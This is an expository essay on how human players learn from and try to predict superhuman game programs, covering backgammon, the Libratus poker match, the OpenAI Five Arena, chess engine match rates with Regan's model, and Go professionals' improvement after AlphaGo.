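Anna has the higher match rate, but her one large mistake, about the size of Sylvester's, makes her error rate more than five times Ben's. One problem with match rates is that they penalise a player for choosing the second of two nearly equal moves, and error rates largely avoid this.

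eXtreme Gammon, a widely used analysis program, multiplies the average loss by 500 to give a performance rating, so Anna would get a 4. The best human players average roughly 3 over many matches, or about 0.006 points per decision. They still make larger errors, but on most plays they choose the program's move or one almost as good.

The number is limited evidence of how well players predict the program because, like a match rate, it does not separate knowledge of the program from skill at the game. A program also grades the plays, so a mistake that player and program share counts as a correct play. Rollouts can be wrong in types of position that the program handles badly, and players who learn those errors from the program will improve their ratings.

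### Why study carries over in backgammon

Memorising positions would not help a backgammon player much. The first roll cannot be a double, so there are only 15 possible opening rolls, but by the third roll there are about 25,000 possibilities. The game's structure helps players apply what they have learned to positions they have not seen.

A backgammon player has about 20 legal plays per roll on average, and an expert can usually dismiss most of them. Deep search is impractical for programs because each roll has 21 possible outcomes, so every step ahead multiplies the number of continuations by several hundred. TD-Gammon therefore relied mainly on evaluating positions, which a human can imitate more easily than a long calculation.

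Tesauro also points out that small changes to a backgammon position usually change the chance of winning only slightly. Players can therefore study a reference position, remember the best play and the reasons for it, and adjust for the differences when a similar position comes up. In chess, moving one pawn by one square can turn a win into a loss, so a similar position is a less reliable guide.

Players don't need to know the program's exact evaluation. TD-Gammon's estimates were often off by a tenth of a point or more, more than many of the differences between good and bad plays. But the candidate plays from any one position lead to similar positions, so the errors were similar and mostly cancelled out when the program compared them. A human who consistently overvalues a type of position can rank the plays correctly for the same reason.

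### Libratus and the overnight repairs

Four professional poker players faced a program that changed while they were learning about it. In January 2017, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm had developed at Carnegie Mellon University. They played heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with hidden cards in which players can bet as much as they have. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm report that Libratus beat each of the four and won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), or about 17,600 big blinds in total.

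*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which Brown recalls giving the four professionals a log of all Libratus's cards at the end of each day. They could therefore check each evening which hands the program had been bluffing with. In ordinary poker, Brown estimates, a player sees an opponent's cards in only about a third of hands.

The players' best prospect was to find bet sizes that Libratus handled badly. Before the match, Libratus had computed a strategy for a simplified game with a limited set of bet sizes. In the first two betting rounds, it usually treated any other bet as the nearest size in the set. Treating a $101 bet as $100 makes little difference, but a $150 bet halfway between two sizes might call for a considerably different response.

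Libratus had a routine for repairing these gaps:

1. At the end of each day, it counted the bet sizes that the four professionals had used in the first betting round.
2. It picked about three that they had used often and that were far from any size in its set.
3. It computed a response to each of them overnight.
4. By morning, it added the responses that were accurate enough to its strategy.

A professional who found a promising bet size and kept using it therefore made the program more likely to add a new response to it. Sandholm stresses in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* that the new responses were not tailored to these four people. They brought the program closer to a strategy that no opponent could exploit, so switching to another player would not have brought the weakness back.

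Libratus also varied its bet sizes from hand to hand. When it began calculating a more detailed strategy later in a hand, it raised or lowered them all by a random percentage of up to 8%. The professionals had to keep working out responses to slightly different bets, so memorised responses were less useful.

The match does not show how much the repairs mattered, because Brown and Sandholm did not play a second match with them switched off. Libratus was already very strong. In tests, it beat Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier poker program, by 63 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The professionals might well have lost to a version without the repairs.

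The players did learn something about Libratus's style. It sometimes bet many times the size of the pot, which strong players had rarely done because they associated it with bad play. Brown remembers experts thinking for five minutes about how to respond. These "overbets" were one of the main things the players planned to use more themselves, and overbetting has since become much more common in high-stakes games.

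### How poker players study solvers

Poker professionals now train with programs called solvers. A player describes a situation by entering the chips, the hands each side might hold and a few permitted bet sizes. The solver plays the situation against itself many times and shifts toward the actions that would have done better. It stops when neither side could gain much by changing strategy, a state close to a Nash equilibrium.

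A poker solver's answer is often a set of probabilities. It might bet with a certain hand 60% of the time and check (decline to bet) the other 40%. Someone who knew this strategy perfectly could still predict its action only 60% of the time, so even complete knowledge of a poker program will not produce a high match rate.

Some of a solver's behaviour follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that on the last round a player bets B into a pot of P, and the opponent has a hand that beats only bluffs. A call wins P + B against a bluff and loses B otherwise. If a fraction f of the bets are bluffs, calling and folding are equally good when f(P + B) = (1 − f)B, which gives f = B/(P + 2B). So a third of pot-sized bets should be bluffs, and two-fifths of bets that are twice the pot. A player who understands this can predict the bluffing rate for a bet size they have never studied, at least in this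 simplified situation, but they can't use the formula to work out which hands to bluff with.

Full solver strategies are far too detailed to memorise. Brown and Sandholm count 55 million combinations of hidden and shared cards in the third betting round and 2.4 billion in the fourth. Even Libratus sorted the 2.4 billion into 1.25 million groups during preparation, although it considered each hand individually when it played. Human players simplify much further by grouping similar shared cards and learning a rule for each group, such as making small bets with most hands when an ace appears and the other cards are unconnected. In their *Science AMA Series*, Sandholm and Brown estimate that humans can manage only one or two bet sizes, while their program could balance ten.

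A player who simplifies the game can lose heavily to an opponent who knows about it. Brown and Sandholm tested this with programs in a small version of poker. One program rounded an unfamiliar bet to the nearest size it knew, and a perfect opponent could win 1.465 big blinds per hand from it. Computing a new response to the actual bet cut this to 0.119. People use different rules from these programs, and few opponents are perfect, so the experiment shows only that coarse rules can expose a player to large losses.

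Measuring how closely a person reproduces a solver is harder than grading backgammon. Training software can calculate how much each choice loses on average against the solver's strategy. But when a solver mixes two actions, both are about equally good against that strategy, so a player who always bluffs with a hand that the solver bluffs half the time loses nothing on this measure, even though an attentive opponent could exploit this. A good test would compare the player's frequencies with the solver's over thousands of hands, including situations the player had not practised. Without such figures, the popularity of solvers shows that professionals find them useful, but not how well professionals can predict what a solver will do.

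### The OpenAI Five Arena

In April 2019 OpenAI let the public look for weaknesses in OpenAI Five, a program that had just beaten the world champions at Dota 2. Each team has five players, who control one hero each and try to destroy a structure in the enemy's base. The program played a restricted version with 17 of the game's 117 heroes. OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-on-one program, and wanted to know whether they could also beat OpenAI Five (OpenAI, 2019).

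*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games during the four-day event and won 99.4% of them. These include 3,140 games that the human teams abandoned, often because they were losing. Excluding those, it won 4,075 games and lost 42, a 99.0% win rate.

Twenty-nine human teams beat OpenAI's bot at least once. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), one team had ten of the 42 wins, which WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* describes as a streak. The other 28 teams shared 32 wins, so most won only once.

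Luck is an unlikely explanation for the team's ten straight wins. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives a win rate of 24% for teams that beat the program at least once. At that rate, the chance of winning ten particular games in a row is less than one in a million. Either the team was much stronger than the other winners or it had found a way to win that it could repeat. WIN.gg reports that OpenAI had switched off the program's learning for the event, and that teams repeated whatever had worked for them.

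Neither GamesBeat nor WIN.gg identifies the team or its method, so it is unclear what the team found. If it found a trick, the trick did not spread far. Three teams had won by the end of the first 1,000 games, and 26 more won in the next 6,257, only a slightly higher rate. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that the community had catalogued the program's weaknesses but found no exploits that were easy to carry out. The winners were also very good at Dota 2. Their average rating was about 6,500, and 63% held the game's highest rank.

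Players learned to describe the program's style. Dotabuff (2019), a Dota 2 statistics site, noted that the program often paid to revive dead heroes immediately and then went back to collecting resources, which in a human usually suggests frustration. But such descriptions left much unexplained. Even OpenAI's developers could only guess why the program sometimes placed several wards, items that reveal part of the map, on the same spot. In its first game against the world champions, it estimated its chance of winning at 95% when most of the developers thought the game was even, and shortly afterwards it won a decisive fight.

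### Would the winning method have survived retraining?

Soon after the Arena, OpenAI trained a new version of OpenAI Five, called Rerun, from scratch. Rerun beat the original's final version in more than 98% of games, but the team that had won ten games in the Arena never got to try its method against Rerun.

Rerun was stronger than OpenAI Five but could have developed the same weakness, since it also learned from self-play in the same environment and with the same network design. Its record against OpenAI Five doesn't show whether the human team's plan would have worked against it, because OpenAI Five may never have used that plan.

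An earlier episode shows that retraining can defeat a human's method. In a 2018 post, OpenAI described a test player who consistently beat its one-against-one program. The developers then varied the conditions of the training games more widely, and the player began to lose. This is the closest available evidence, though it involves only one player and a simpler form of the game. It suggests that the ten-win team's method might not have lasted if OpenAI had trained specifically against it.

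### Complexity, feedback and change

The three games gave people very different opportunities to learn.

| | Choices | Feedback | Changes to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | About 20 legal plays per roll | Cost of every decision, available after each game | None between versions |
| Poker against Libratus | Hidden cards and almost any bet size | Results of each hand, plus a full log every evening | New responses overnight, different bet sizes each hand |
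| Dota 2 against OpenAI Five | 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions at each of about 20,000 steps | Mostly a win or loss after about 45 minutes | None during the four days |

Backgammon offered the best conditions in all three respects (a stable program, practice time and feedback), so it is impossible to tell which mattered most. The Arena shows that a stable program is not enough. OpenAI Five stayed the same throughout, but its opponents played it for an average of two and a half hours and rarely learned which of their many decisions had lost the game. The poker professionals had much better feedback and far more practice, but their opponent was a program that repaired the gaps they used most.

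Knowledge of good play also survives changes to a program better than knowledge of its mistakes, as it did in chess and checkers. Backgammon programs have improved greatly since TD-Gammon, but each is still built to find the best play, so most of what players learned from one should help them predict the next, with corrections such as the return of the slot for 2-1. In poker, the professionals' understanding of overbets remained useful after their match with Libratus, but during the match a bet size that exposed a gap in its strategy could stop working by the next morning.

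## How often elite chess players choose the engine's move, 1998 to 2026

Since the late 1990s, chess professionals have had strong engines at home that can evaluate every move they play, much as backgammon players have. Chess also has millions of recorded games, so researchers can track how often players chose the engine's move over several decades.

### Preparing with engines

Players are not allowed to use engines during a tournament game, but they rely on them before and after. A professional typically runs an engine on the critical positions of an opening, saves its recommended answer to each plausible reply, and memorises the file. TechSpot reported in 2026 that masters often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following sequences that both players know lead to an equal position.

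The file's owner can correctly predict the engine's move in each of the many positions it stores. The German grandmaster and trainer Jan Gustafsson calls uncritical reliance on the file "hitting spacebar", after the key that plays the engine's top move. The knowledge this gives a player is a local heuristic, because it can fail outside the stored positions. According to TechSpot, a player looks strong while the opponent follows the file but can lose without understanding why once the opponent leaves it.

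Professionals also review their own games with an engine. This might teach them more about how it plays, because they chose their own moves before seeing the engine's. But these reviews leave no record of predictions that anyone could score.

### When people stopped adding much to the team

In June 1998 Kasparov and Topalov played a six-game match in León, Spain, and both could consult a computer at the board. Kasparov called the format Advanced Chess. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers, but the match in León ended 3–3. In a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books, Kasparov wrote that the computer had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

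In 2005 the website Playchess held a freestyle tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov credited their skill at choosing which positions the engines should analyze deeply. Engines of that time still misjudged blocked positions, as Nakamura showed against Rybka in 2008, so a person who knew when to distrust them could add a lot to a team's play.

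A person can improve on the engine's moves only by overruling it correctly. Suppose a correct override adds 0.02 to the team's expected score and a wrong one subtracts 0.04. More than two-thirds of the person's overrides must then be correct to raise the team's score on average. If a stronger engine reduces the gain from a correct override to 0.005, more than eight-ninths must be correct.

Correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, suggests that people can now add little to an engine's play. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines, and well over 90% of the games in its recent world championship finals have been draws. People had probably stopped improving results much by the late 2010s, though no experiment has established the date. The draws are indirect evidence, because two players who both corrected their engines well would also draw most of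 their games.

Correspondence players say they still choose the openings and decide which lines get days of computing time. Some also look for positions that engines evaluate badly, such as fortresses. Finding them would require predicting where an engine fails, but so few games are decisive that the results can't show how well anyone does this.

### Regan's model of human move choice

Kenneth Regan's model predicts what a human player will do from an engine's evaluation of each legal move and a few numbers describing the player's skill. It has no information about the pieces or the board. According to *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026), FIDE, the international chess federation, uses his system to detect cheating.

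In *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, Regan (2024) illustrates the two main skill parameters with two former world champions. Sensitivity, s, describes how well a player notices small differences between moves, and lower values are better. Regan associates it with Anatoly Karpov, who was known for exploiting small advantages. Consistency, c, describes how well a player avoids large mistakes, and higher values are better. Regan associates it with Mikhail Tal, who thrived in tactical complications.

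Let p₁ be the probability that the player chooses the engine's first choice, and let δᵢ be how much worse another move i is, in pawns. The probability of move i is then

pᵢ = p₁^E, where E = e^((δᵢ/s)^c)

and the probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1. For a move as good as the best one, E is 1, so the two moves are equally likely. E grows as the move gets worse. Because p₁ is less than 1, raising it to a higher power gives a smaller probability.

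Regan fitted the parameters to a tournament in Montreal in 1979, where the two champions shared first place. He gives s = 0.016 and c = 0.307 for Karpov and s = 0.026 and c = 0.365 for Tal in *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (Regan, 2025). Suppose a position has only three legal moves: A is best, B is 0.10 pawns worse and C is 0.40 pawns worse. With Karpov's parameters, the calculation goes as follows:

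1. For B, δ/s is 0.10/0.016 = 6.25. Raised to the power 0.307, this gives about 1.76, and e^1.76 is about 5.8.
2. The same steps for C give about 14.7.
3. The probabilities must satisfy p₁ + p₁^5.8 + p₁^14.7 = 1, which gives p₁ ≈ 0.77.

| Move | Pawns worse than the best | Probability with Karpov's parameters | Probability with Tal's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 76.6% | 75.3% |
| B | 0.10 | 21.4% | 23.3% |
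| C | 0.40 | 2.0% | 1.4% |

Karpov's parameters give a slightly better chance of finding the best move, while Tal's give a smaller chance of making the larger mistake. The example leaves out some scaling and a third parameter, so the percentages are only illustrative.

A more common formula multiplies p₁ by a factor that shrinks as δ grows. Regan found in 2008 that it fitted chess poorly, according to his University at Buffalo course notes, *CSE702 Spring 2025 Week 5* (2025). His own formula also had two errors. It gave equally good moves the same probability, but players chose the first one on the engine's list much more often, although they couldn't see the list. His correction makes each further tied move about 0.6 times as likely as the one before. The formula also wrongly made the engine's first choice the most likely human move in every position.

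The engine's shallower searches helped with both problems. People are drawn to moves that look good at low depth, even when a deeper search finds something better, so Regan added a term for this to the model. The current model predicts an inferior move as the most likely choice in 10–20% of positions, and its predictions are 2–3 percentage points better overall. People therefore agree with the engine most readily when shallow and deep searches find the same move.

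### Match rates, memory and easy moves

To screen a player, Regan adds up the probabilities p₁ over the positions and compares the total with the actual number of matches. If p₁ is 0.5 in each of 200 positions, the model predicts 100 matches with a standard deviation of about 7. *Chess Signatures of Play* puts the usual threshold for suspicion at about four standard deviations above the prediction, which here is 129 matches, or 64.5%.

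A player with special knowledge of the engine should also match it more often than their rating predicts. But Regan fitted the model to games from 2010 to 2019, when most serious players already trained with engines. The baseline therefore includes whatever they had all learned about engines, so the comparison can't reveal it.

Regan's charts in the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 3* show that the match rate in those games rises gradually with rating. By contrast, when *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* tested versions of Leela on fast online games between amateurs, one strong version chose the human's move 40% of the time whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. No version exceeded 46%.

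Memorised openings can raise the match rate considerably. Suppose a professional plays 20 engine moves from memory in a 40-move game, then finds the engine's move half the time. The match rate is 75% for the whole game, 69% counting from move 9, as Regan does by default, and 67% counting from move 11, compared with 50% for the moves the player had to find at the board.

Easy positions matter at least as much. Regan estimates a rating from the quality of a set of moves and calls it an Intrinsic Performance Rating. He calculated it for players rated 2000 to 2200 at the 2024 World Senior Team Championship and sorted their moves by thinking time.

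| Time spent on the move | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| At most 10 seconds | 3235 ± 90 |
| At most 30 seconds | 2860 ± 75 |
| 5 to 10 minutes | 1460 ± 85 |
| 10 to 15 minutes | 1235 ± 170 |

On their fastest moves, these strong amateurs played far better than any human world champion. Memorised openings don't explain this, because their estimated rating on moves of at most ten seconds was still 3220 when Regan started counting at move 16. Players move quickly when the right move is obvious and think longest when they are in difficulty, so thinking longer probably did not cause the bad moves. The same players could therefore look like excellent or very poor predictors of an engine, depending on which positions a test used.

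### Four decades of elite games

*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) is the largest study of how elite play changed over time. It covers the 20 highest-rated players, the 20 best under 20 and the 20 best over 65 in each year from 1985 to 2021. The researchers used these players' slow tournament games, leaving out the first ten moves and everything after move 60. This left more than 11.6 million decisions, half of them by the opponents. They compared these decisions with the choices of Stockfish 16 at a search depth of 15.

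The study concludes that elite players improved steadily over the four decades, with no period of especially rapid progress among the top 20. But in its fitted curves, the top players' accuracy changed little until the mid-1990s, rose until the early 2010s and then levelled off. Between 1995 and 2010, the share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice grew by only about 2%. An earlier study by Strittmatter and colleagues found a gain of more than 8% over the same years, but it covered only world champions and their opponents.

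Bilalić and colleagues attribute only one distinct jump to computers, among juniors around 1999. Home computers, strong engines and the internet were all spreading as these players grew up, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from engines. For example, a young player in a country with few grandmasters could now download thousands of games and find strong opponents online. Seniors also improved suddenly in the mid-2010s, but data on earlier seniors are sparse, so the jump may only reflect better records.

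Accuracy among the top 20 players rose with the rating of the best commercial engine, with a correlation of 0.75. Any two quantities that both grow over 37 years tend to correlate, so this is weak evidence of a causal link.

Memorising about one more opening move per game could account for most or all of the small increase in matches, even if nobody played better after the opening. In a 40-move game, the study counts 30 moves. If a player who matches the engine half the time memorises one more engine move, the match rate rises from 50% to almost 52%. The study can't separate this effect from real improvement at the board.

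Neural-network engines such as AlphaZero and Leela, which arrived in the late 2010s, made no clear difference to the top players' accuracy. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (Bilalić and Vaci, 2024), an earlier analysis of 2.8 million decisions, had reported considerable benefits for adult elite players, but the larger study did not confirm them. Accuracy fell in 2020 and 2021, and Bilalić and colleagues suggest that faster time limits or playing from home during the pandemic may have been responsible. They also note that the older engines were already far stronger than any human, so players may have had little more to learn from a slightly stronger one.

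Chess computers seem to have helped weaker players before they helped the elite. Gaessler and Piezunka's *Training with AI* (2023) compared West German players, who could buy chess computers during the 1980s, with Soviet players, who mostly could not. According to Bilalić and colleagues, the West Germans improved more, but the computers helped only players weaker than the machines. This fits the later gains among the elite, who had no stronger machine to practise against until around 2000. Neither study asked anyone to predict a computer's move.

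### Why better moves are weaker evidence than predictions

Stockfish 16 came out in 2023, two years after the last games in the study by Bilalić and colleagues, so none of the players had seen it when they played. Those who played in 1985 hadn't seen any comparable engine. A rising match rate with Stockfish 16 therefore shows that players were choosing better moves, whether they learned them from engines, books, coaches or each other, but not that they were learning about that engine.

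People can also choose an engine's move without much skill. Regan's course notes describe several hundred positions in which at least five moves were within 0.20 pawns of the best. Players rated below 1550 still chose the engine's top move clearly more often than any other. They would probably have struggled to explain why it was better than the alternatives, let alone predict when the engine would play an unexpected move.

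In a real prediction test, the most informative positions would be those where the player would choose a different move from the engine's. A grandmaster who correctly predicts "I would castle, but Stockfish will push the pawn" shows knowledge of the engine that goes beyond skill at chess. A game record contains only the castling move, which is counted as a miss when compared with the engine's choice.

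### Can players tell an engine from a person?

*Turing Tests in Chess* (Eisma, Koerts and de Winter, 2024), a study at Delft University of Technology, came closer to testing knowledge of engines. It asked 24 players to decide whether they were facing a person or a program. Each played eight games as White with five minutes on the clock, starting from a roughly level position after nine moves to rule out memorised openings. Every opponent replied after about ten seconds, so players could not identify a program by its speed.

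In Koerts's master's thesis, *Assessing perceived Humanness of Artificial Intelligence in Chess* (2024), each player faced four opponents twice: a human amateur, Maia (a neural network trained to imitate human players), Stockfish 16 at a low setting, and Stockfish 16 at full strength. The thesis also reports how confident the players were, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Opponent | Judged human | Judged engine | Correct | Average confidence |
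|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 34 | 14 | 71% | 5.1 |
| Maia | 33 | 15 | 31% | 5.0 |
| Stockfish, low setting | 18 | 30 | 63% | 4.9 |
| Stockfish, full strength | 12 | 36 | 75% | 5.4 |

The players correctly identified whether their opponent was a human or an engine in 60% of all games. Always answering "engine" would have been right in 75%, though the players didn't know that three of the four opponents were engines. They were also poorly calibrated, since they were almost as confident about Maia, which they mistook for a human in more than two-thirds of its games, as about the actual human.

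The players may have been able to recognise full-strength Stockfish without knowing how it plays. They scored one point out of 48 against it and 36 out of 48 against the human, and they identified the opponent correctly in 73% of these games. Guessing "engine" after every loss and "human" after every win would have been right about 86% of the time, counting a draw as half a success. Eisma and colleagues acknowledge that differences in strength make it hard to isolate the effect of playing style.

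The players' spoken comments suggest that Stockfish's best moves did not look especially strange to them. In Koerts's analysis, they made roughly four remarks about unexpected or illogical events against full-strength Stockfish, about as many as against the human. They made more than six against the low setting, which deliberately plays some inferior moves. Some players took a simple error as proof that their opponent was human, while others thought similar errors came from a weak engine.

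Stronger players more often recognised full-strength Stockfish and more often mistook Maia for a human, but neither tendency was statistically significant among the 24 participants. The average player had an online rating of 1564 and played against engines only a few times a year. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about professionals who study Stockfish every day, and nobody has published a comparable test of them.

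### Choosing the second-best move on purpose

Some grandmasters now deliberately avoid the engine's first choice. TechSpot describes a game from the 2024 Candidates Tournament, which decides who challenges the world champion. Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu, then 18, answered the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest and most analysed openings, with a move that engines had long rated below the standard ones. Peter Leko, a former challenger for the world title, said during the broadcast that he had not seen it in 25 years. Praggnanandhaa's opponent had to think for himself and lost. In the same tournament, Nakamura tried a little-studied branch of a common opening and drew.

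The engine may evaluate these players' moves correctly, but its evaluation leaves out how hard the position will be for a person who has not studied it. TechSpot is therefore not quite right to say that the players exploit the engines' blind spots. Doggers told Bloomberg, in remarks TechSpot quotes, that players have given up on getting a clear advantage from the opening and now look for surprising moves that the computer still rates as equal.

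In a forum discussion, *AI Perfected Chess. Humans Made It Unpredictable Again* (GMoromisato, 2026), a commenter called NitpickLawyer objects that grandmasters analyse these surprising lines heavily with engines too. According to the commenter, they look for moves that are inferior only if the opponent finds a correct reply that may be 10 to 15 moves deep, and Carlsen has been doing this for years.

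The objection is convincing as far as the engine is concerned, because Doggers's description assumes that the player has checked the move with a computer and so doesn't need to predict the engine's evaluation. The skill lies mainly in predicting which lines the opponent has not memorised and will find difficult. Two games from one tournament can't show how often such predictions succeed.

The practice also makes match rates harder to interpret. A grandmaster who knows the engine's first choice but plays the second is counted as missing it, the same as a player who didn't know it. Regan prefers a measure that also accepts the engine's second and third choices if they are at most half a pawn worse. It would credit many of these deliberate deviations, but also lucky guesses.

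## Go professionals after AlphaGo, 2016 to 2026

Go players had about two years to adjust to machines overtaking them, compared with decades for chess players. At the start of 2016, no program had beaten a top professional in an even game. By 2018, professionals could run a program stronger than themselves on a home computer. Because the change was so sudden, researchers can compare professional play just before and just after it.

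In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Stones never move, but a connected group comes off the board when the opponent fills the last of its liberties, the empty points next to it. Black plays first, so White receives compensation, often 7.5 points.

### Lee Sedol's forecast and move 37

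In March 2016 Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest Go players in history, played five games in Seoul against AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang et al., 2023) reports that Lee and other experts expected him to win all five. That was reasonable given the only AlphaGo games they had seen, from its 5–0 win over the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, in which professionals found plenty of mistakes. But AlphaGo had trained for another five months, and it beat Lee 4–1. Similarly, Kasparov had misjudged Deep Blue in 1997 because he knew only the previous year's version.

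In game 2, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Professionals usually avoided such a move so early in a game because it lets the opponent collect territory along the fourth line. Michael Redmond, the professional commentating in English, found the move very strange, and his co-commentator thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui was puzzled at first but soon called it beautiful. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying.

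AlphaGo's developers later found that one of its networks, trained on human games, had given a human about a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37. Knowledge of how strong humans play was therefore almost useless for predicting the move, which AlphaGo found through its search.

Most professionals came to regard AlphaGo's move 37 as excellent. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) evaluated the game with KataGo, a later program, and found that AlphaGo's winning chances rose most sharply around move 50. This doesn't count against move 37, because an engine's evaluation already assumes good play by both sides and so rises mainly when the opponent makes a mistake.

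Two games later, Lee played an unexpected move in the middle of the board, and AlphaGo answered it badly. AlphaGo then made several moves that commentators again found strange. This time the moves were bad, and Lee won his only game of the match.

Lee Sedol told The New York Times that AlphaGo had made him question human creativity and wonder whether the moves he knew were right. Any remaining doubts about the program's strength ended around New Year 2017, when a new version won 60 fast online games in a row against leading professionals.

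### Programs that professionals could question

DeepMind published games and methods but never released AlphaGo. Professionals could replay its moves and discuss the reasons for them, but they couldn't see what it would play in a different position. In February 2017 the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto updated his program Leela with the kind of deep learning AlphaGo used. In October he released Leela Zero, an open-source program based on the published method of AlphaGo's successor, and the South Korean national team began training with it. KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, later became a standard tool.

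For any position, these programs show several candidate moves, each with a winning probability and a likely continuation. KataGo also estimates the final margin in points and who will control each part of the board. The margin is useful because winning probabilities barely move once a game is nearly decided. If a player who leads by 20 points makes a three-point mistake near the end, the winning probability may stay at 99%, but the estimated lead falls to 17.

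Choi and colleagues quote two interviews with Shin Jin-seo, who ranked first in the world in 2020 and played a handicap series against KataGo in 2026. Shin has used a program since 2017. He studies its suggested moves and also uses it to predict what opponents will play early in the game. This works best if they have studied similar programs. Professionals used to meet after a game to discuss where it had gone wrong. Shin says this has become almost meaningless, because the program shows how much each move lowers a player's chance of winning. He calls a drop from 60% to 40% an error, and one from 80% to 20% a critical mistake.

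Professionals therefore now get feedback on every decision, as backgammon players do. The program can show that a move lowers the estimated chance of winning by 20 percentage points and how play might continue, but players have to work out the reason themselves.

### Seventy-one years of professional moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, graded more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work had found that learning from programs was concentrated there. They graded each move in three steps:

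1. KataGo chose its own move in the same position.
2. It estimated the player's chance of winning after its own move and after the professional's.
3. The researchers subtracted the difference between the two from 100 to get the quality of the decision.

If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the professional's gives 49%, for example, the decision scores 97.

Shin and colleagues found that, after allowing for differences between players, decision quality had changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo, although they had expected more progress. Decision quality then rose clearly after the events of 2016 and 2017.

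They also measured how early each game diverged from all earlier recorded games. If a game's first nine moves matched an earlier game but its first ten did not, the tenth was the new move. The novelty score was 60 minus the new move's number, so this game would score 50. New moves tend to come later as the record of past games grows, but after 2016 they suddenly came earlier.

The quality of these new moves changed more than that of familiar ones. The table gives the study's estimates in percentage points of winning probability, relative to a familiar move played before AlphaGo.

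| | Familiar moves | New moves |
|---|---|---|
| Before superhuman programs | 0 | −0.61 |
| After superhuman programs | +0.60 | +0.50 |

Before AlphaGo, a professional who departed from known sequences of moves lost an extra 0.61 points on average. Afterwards, the extra loss was about 0.1 points. These amounts are small for a single move, but a player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an average gain of 0.6 points per move adds up to about 18 points over the opening.

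### Did players memorise the better moves?

Professionals improved even on moves that differed from KataGo's, which memorising its moves would not explain by itself. About 40% of all the moves in the study matched KataGo's, and when Shin and colleagues removed these, the quality of the rest still rose by a similar amount. Professionals' replies also improved when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's recommended line.

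Moves 21 to 50 did too. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that was new to the record, and nobody could have memorised the best reply to every such position. The researchers also added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, dated just before AlphaGo's victory. If professionals had copied their new moves from such games, many would no longer have counted as new, but the trend hardly changed.

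These tests make it unlikely that players simply copied long sequences, but they are weaker evidence against memorising parts of the board. Go openings are largely local, and play in a corner often follows a standard sequence, so four familiar corners can make up a board that nobody has seen before. A professional who plays a memorised corner sequence at move 25 may therefore seem to be improvising.

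Players could also have memorised moves that KataGo did not choose. Go programs differ in their first choices, so a player who learned Leela Zero's might be playing KataGo's second. Shin and colleagues would count that move as a departure from KataGo's choice, although the player had memorised it and it was better than what professionals used to play. Professionals also study replies to common mistakes, so they may still be prepared when an opponent departs from KataGo's choice. Shin and colleagues conclude only that memorisation can't be the whole explanation, and their evidence supports that.

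### How far into the game the improvement reaches

If professionals had learned to think more like the programs, their play should also have improved later in the game, when preparation helps less. Three studies examined this and found somewhat different results.

*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) analysed 1.3 million moves by South Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. On average, the winning probability after a professional's move was 3.52 percentage points lower than after Leela Zero's choice. Over this period, the gap shrank for each player's first 50 moves, or roughly the first 100 moves of the game, but not for each player's next 90.

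Choi and colleagues compared professionals' moves in 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019 with Leela Zero's choices. Over the first 30 moves, professionals gave up 2.47 points per move before Leela's release in February 2017 and 0.756 points less per move afterwards. After the release, they also matched Leela Zero's first choice more often and made about a third fewer errors that lost 10 points or more.

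The effect per move was smaller when the analysis included later moves. Players under 27 gained 0.203 points per move more than older players over the first 30 moves, but only 0.050 more over the first 180. Each player makes 15 of the first 30 moves and 90 of the first 180, so the total advantage grew from about 3.0 points to 4.5. The 75 later moves added only about 1.5 points, or 0.02 per move, a tenth of the early figure. This calculation is rough because many games end before move 180.

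| Study | Program used for grading | Where play improved |
|---|---|---|
| Shin, Kim and Kim | Leela Zero | Roughly the first 100 moves, with no gain afterwards |
| Choi and colleagues | Leela Zero | Most in the first 30 moves, less as later moves are included |
| Shin and colleagues | KataGo | Up to about move 50, in a study of the first 60 |

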